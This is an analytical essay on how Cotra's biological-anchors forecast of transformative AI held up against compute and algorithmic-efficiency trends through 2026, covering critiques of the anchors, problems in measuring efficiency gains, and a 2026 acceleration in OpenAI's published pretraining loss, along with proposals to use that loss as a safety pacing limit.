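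| Gain from 2020 to 2025 | Cotra | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Effective compute | 4.35 | 6.1 |

Since the forecast of training compute was almost exactly right, nearly the whole error up to that point lies in algorithmic efficiency.

Alexander's explanation leaves out Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. The wait of 11.7 years assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Under the medium horizon hypothesis, Cotra let them reduce the requirement by at most a factor of 1,000. Improving threefold a year, they would reach that limit in 2026. Spending and hardware would have to supply the other nine orders of magnitude, which would take until 2036 at a combined growth of 3.6 times a year. So a reader who had known the true rate in 2020 but kept Cotra's limits would still have forecast a date about five years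 too late. Someone could still defend those limits by arguing that gains on language models don't fully carry over to a transformative model.

### What the 2025 update changed

Crox's update compares growth of about 12 times a year with an original figure of 2.5, which describes the default settings of Davidson's interactive model. The 12 is the same threefold gain in algorithms multiplied by Epoch AI's direct estimate of growth in training compute, then 4 to 5 times a year. Alexander's 3.6, which also covers Cotra's inputs, is instead the product of separate trends in spending, chip prices and the length of training runs. Crox noticed that Epoch AI's separate estimates, spending growth of 2.6 times a year and a 35 per cent improvement in hardware, multiply to 3.5 rather than its headline figure of 4.6.

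Using a yearly growth factor of 12 instead of 10.7 shortens the time needed to grow by twelve orders of magnitude by about half a year. Using 2.5 instead of 3.6 as the expected factor lengthens it by almost nine years, so the size of the forecasters' error depends considerably on which version of the forecast one compares with the data.

Alexander reported that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox had made a second change, to the compute requirement.

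| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Average of three scenarios (2026, 2027–28 and 2035) | 2030 |

To get the lower requirement, Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1 to 100 per cent automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Together, these gave a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms, where Davidson had used 10³⁶. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5 per cent figure was hard to support with evidence and considered anything from 1 to 10 per cent reasonable.

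The lower compute requirement alone moved the date by eight years, and the measured trends alone moved it by five to six. The updated model's agreement with the dates people were discussing in 2026 is therefore due at least as much to a new judgement about the requirement as to better data on the trends. Crox entered the trends conservatively, which is one reason their effect is smaller than in other updates.

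### Did the choice of anchor matter?

Alexander argued that the much-criticised anchors had made little difference. In his account, the highest and lowest ones cancel out, leaving the result close to the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. Deleting all the others barely changes the model's estimates.

This is right for the median. The median of the medium horizon hypothesis is 11.5 orders of magnitude above the largest runs of 2020, and the median of the whole distribution is about 12 above them. With growth of 10.7 times a year, that difference amounts to about six months.

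Alexander also wrote that the differences between the horizons hardly matter compared with a distance of twelve orders of magnitude. That is harder to accept, because the medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart.

| Hypothesis | Distance in orders of magnitude | Year reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 8 | 2027 |
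| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 15 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 18 | 2037 |

The short-horizon and long-horizon dates were 13 years apart at the growth Cotra expected. Faster growth has narrowed the gap to about seven years, but that is still more than half of the wait in the corrected forecast. Deleting the low anchors leaves the median unchanged but removes most of the probability of transformative AI before 2030.

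Alexander confused two terms in one of his arguments about the anchors. He considered the horizon of seconds ruled out because METR had found that AI models already complete tasks that take people hours. But METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon length concerns training. Language models learn largely by predicting one token at a time, and they now complete long tasks. If anything, this favours a short effective horizon, although developers also train the models on longer tasks afterwards. The absence of transformative AI does not rule out the seconds hypothesis yet either, because effective compute would pass its median only in late 2027.

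### Replies to the retrospective

Critics of the retrospective objected to the idea that unreasonable estimates can cancel out. Averaging several noisy measurements of the same quantity removes some of the noise, but Cotra's hypotheses are rival accounts of what training requires, and at most one or two of them can be close to the truth. The median falls near the middle hypothesis because Cotra placed roughly equal weight on either side of it. The critics also saw no connection between the amount of computation in nematodes and the way people evolved. They thought a method that produced such an anchor had probably gone wrong elsewhere too, so they distrusted its middle estimates as well.

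A related objection concerns rough estimates made by multiplying several guesses. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly offset one another and the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. This works only if every error is small. Cotra's horizon length could be wrong by a factor of 10,000, which is too large for errors in the other terms to offset.

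These objections are weaker against Karnofsky's use of the anchors as an upper limit. But Alexander had suggested that the averaging might have worked as intended, while allowing that it might also have been luck. We can't tell which from a single forecast whose outcome isn't yet known.

The critics also disagreed with Alexander about Yudkowsky, who had expected a shift in methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander saw no such shift by 2026. He noted a jump in METR's time horizons around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation for each answer, but thought it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. The critics thought this was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much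 as GPT-4, yet it was still much more capable. But one reader pointed out that longer answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so they can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute.

Both sides could agree about the date. Yudkowsky had reasoned that AI would arrive before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better. Alexander gave him credit for this reasoning, though he thought the first possibility was coming true.

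### Whether the error was avoidable

Astral Codex Ten quotes two people who had doubted Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. Nostalgebraist, a blogger, argued that Cotra's model was mostly a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and added in passing that this forecast had very little basis. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Hobbhahn also argued that using single values for chip prices and algorithmic progress made the model overconfident. Alexander thought that a formal analysis with distributions for these inputs might have shown that they were crucial.

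Cotra lengthened the halving times for algorithmic progress that she found in the literature, but that adjustment explains less than half of the error. Even Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted halving time of 16 months for image classifiers corresponds to efficiency growing by a factor of only 1.7 a year.

In hindsight, the same paper's translation result was a better guide. The compute needed to match an early translation system had fallen 61-fold in three years, or almost fourfold a year. With that rate and Cotra's expected growth in training compute, the wait is 11.6 years, almost the same as with Epoch AI's data. In 2020 there were good reasons to prefer the image results, which covered seven years and more models. But including all the evidence would have required a range of perhaps 1.2 to 4 times a year, and Cotra's spreadsheet took only one number per hypothesis.

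A commenter on the retrospective suggested, less charitably, that social pressure might have settled the approximate date in advance, without anyone intending to deceive. In that case, had Cotra estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted some other input until the date again sounded reasonable. As evidence, the commenter cited her 2022 revision, which moved in the same direction as general opinion, though she attributed it largely to further thought and conversation.

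Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress had existed, so Cotra had little freedom to choose another value. The commenter answered that her revision had found about five ways to bring the date forward without raising that value. The translation figure also suggests that she had more freedom than Alexander allowed. It is therefore possible that she used this freedom to reach a conventional answer, but having it is not evidence that she did. The commenter admitted that the hypothesis is very hard to test.

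### What a gain in efficiency depends on

Others dispute Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold rate. Crox's conservative scenario used 1.5 times a year, because some critics thought Epoch AI had overestimated the gain. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold annual gains inside AI companies. If training compute grows 3.6 times a year, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would take 16.4 years at the lower rate and 7.7 years at the higher one.

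Some of this disagreement comes from poor data. Much of it remains even with perfect data, because a gain in efficiency is a comparison:

**efficiency gain = compute that the old algorithms would need ÷ compute that the new algorithms use**

Both amounts refer to the same level of performance, so someone has to choose the task, the measure of performance and the level. The old algorithms may never have reached that level, in which case the numerator is an extrapolation.

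The performance level matters because matching an old result with less compute is different from advancing the frontier. A researcher who measures how little compute today's methods need to match AlexNet is studying a problem that the field solved in 2012. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements, and hard ones. Image classification at AlexNet's level was an easy task, but the forecast needed the rate of progress at the frontier.

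Developers often train a small model on far more data than is optimal for the compute they spend, because a small model is cheaper to run. Such a model may catch up with an older one many times its size. That is useful to customers, but it doesn't mean that a given amount of training compute now produces a better model.

Since May 2024, programmers have competed to train a copy of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, to a set loss on a given dataset as fast as they can. Because the model, data and target stay the same, the contest gives a clean record of improvement. But the improvement has come in bursts separated by pauses, and the model is tiny by the standards of 2026.

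The size of the training run is a problem because some algorithms help large runs more than small ones, so no single number describes such an algorithm's efficiency. The transformer beats older designs at today's scale but does worse than they do in small models. Davidson illustrates the effect with invented numbers for a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient in one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

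Davidson describes two ways a company could calculate its progress over a year. Suppose it trained its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.

| | Natural calculation | Calculation at constant scale |
|---|---|---|
| Run with the 2026 algorithms | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |

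The natural calculation includes the extra benefit the new algorithms get from the larger run. Davidson guesses that companies use this calculation and wants them to publish the figures for the constant-scale version too.

Whether the figure should include the benefit of a larger training run depends on the forecast. Davidson asks whether AI could improve its own software explosively while the supply of chips stays nearly fixed, so his forecast needs a figure that excludes that benefit. Cotra assumes in her model that runs keep growing, and asks how much compute the algorithms of 2020 would have needed to match the model that someone eventually trains, so her figure should include it.

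Davidson expects the difference to be small if companies compare algorithms every few months. In his example, the advantage of the mixture of experts rises steadily from 1.1 to 4 over five orders of magnitude of compute, so each fivefold increase in compute raises it by about 20 per cent. The effect is small when comparing one year's model with the next, but large when comparing 2020 with 2026 or restating a modern training run in terms of 2020 algorithms.

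The choice of performance measure may cause the largest differences. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, comparing those whose base versions, before any further training, predicted text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose over time, at 52 per cent of the speed of the best open models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). The result was about the same whether Ivanov tested prediction on code, web pages or mixed text. Measuring algorithmic progress by prediction alone would therefore have missed about half of the improvement in these models. Ivanov was unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

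### A break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of how well its base models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued that companies should use this measure to compare their models and to agree on safety limits.

The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss that Epoch AI used in the Direct Approach. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then takes the negative of its natural logarithm. A probability of one quarter gives 1.39, and one half gives 0.69. Log-perplexity is the average of these values over every token in a test text, so a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI took its test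 text from its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record of 13 base models since GPT-3.5 for METR. They fitted two straight lines and estimated from the data where the first ended and the second began.

| Period | Fall in log-perplexity per year | Rise in the typical probability of the right token |
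|---|---|---|
| 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 | 2% a year |
| After February 2026 | 0.156 | 17% a year |

The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. At these rates, seven months after the break bring as much progress as four years before it. The last column is calculated from the slopes, and "typical" means the geometric average. The fit leaves out one unreleased model that appears in OpenAI's chart.

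An acceleration is surprising because ordinary scaling would produce a slowdown. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the excess loss shrinks by the same percentage each year, so it falls by a smaller amount each year.

The ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. There are so few models after the break that one or two can change the slope considerably.

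The measurement could also be faulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens under the old system and a model's average loss is 0.50. If the new system divides the same passage into 90 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has an average loss of 0.56. This apparent setback of 0.06 would hide more than two years of progress at the earlier rate and make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worried that the whole shape of the curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI describes the test set as small.

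An anonymous forum user, gw (2026), thought in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explained most of the break, if the break is real. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements together and caught up on the larger runs it had missed. The largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra leave enough time. The user did not claim to be certain, but criticised METR for leaving this explanation out of its analysis.

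If the acceleration is lasting, 0.156 a year is the rate to extrapolate. If OpenAI was catching up, the average over the whole period is a better guide. Three years at the slow rate and nine months at the fast one average about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the old rate and a third of the new one. The chart alone doesn't show which explanation is right. OpenAI plotted the models by date, and Raschka wished for the same plot against training FLOP, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

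Even with the compute figures, converting a fall in loss into a gain in effective compute requires an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach. The table shows what each annual fall would mean under two invented numbers: a log-perplexity of 0.6 at the break, and a halving of excess loss with every hundredfold increase in effective compute.

| Lowest possible loss | Effective compute growth for a fall of 0.022 | Effective compute growth for a fall of 0.156 |
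|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 times | 7 times |
| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 130 times |

The same measured acceleration could mean that growth has returned to normal or that it has gone far above normal. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses.

### Loss and capability accelerated at different times

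Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so most of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

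Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect because it describes the model before that stage begins.

In 2026 the pattern reversed. The loss began to fall quickly in February, but according to Techkoll, METR found no corresponding break in Epoch AI's index or its own index. Three METR researchers tentatively suggested that models may also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and both indexes let models produce as much as they need. Progress in that skill could raise the scores while the loss barely moves, and slower progress in it could keep a falling loss from showing in the scores. The balance between the two kinds of progress may have shifted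 from one OpenAI model to the next.

Different capability measures also show different trends. Epoch AI found accelerations in every measure it examined except an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On this benchmark, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers' recent reinforcement learning had not targeted such conditions.

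A forecaster would have found near stagnation in algorithmic efficiency from 2023 to 2025 using OpenAI's loss, but the fastest progress on record using the capability index. The capability index seems the better choice for forecasting transformative AI, since the economic effects depend on finished models. But it is less stable, because its scores depend on which benchmarks it includes and which skills developers are currently training, whereas a company can measure the loss of every model it has built on the same held-out text.

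### Depending on what companies disclose

Nobody outside OpenAI could have detected the break in its loss, because the public can't run the base models and the test text is private. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

Cotra welcomed the decision and hoped that other companies would do the same. Anthropic did so within two weeks, when Kaplan (2026) published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that AI companies rarely share this kind of data. The companies used different test texts, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when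 OpenAI's was flat. This makes an industry-wide break in pretraining progress look less likely, and fits the suggestion that OpenAI was partly catching up.

These voluntary disclosures are also limited as evidence because companies choose when to publish, which models to include and which details to withhold. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence behind METR's assessment. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set for all the leading companies, which would make levels comparable. But it would not reveal training compute or how new algorithms perform at an older scale, and without that information outsiders still can't tell how much progress came from bigger runs and how much from better methods.

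Pachocki's proposal could even make the loss a worse measurement. He suggests that companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Companies would then have a reason to keep their measured loss high. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its log-perplexity would be infinite. A company might raise the loss more subtly through its choice of training data or by dividing text into tokens differently. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would have to inspect both the data and the algorithms.

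Under a limit, companies could also keep discovering more efficient algorithms without training models that use them. The published curve would stay level while the unused improvements accumulated. If a company then abandoned the limit, its next model would show a sudden break much like the one in February 2026.
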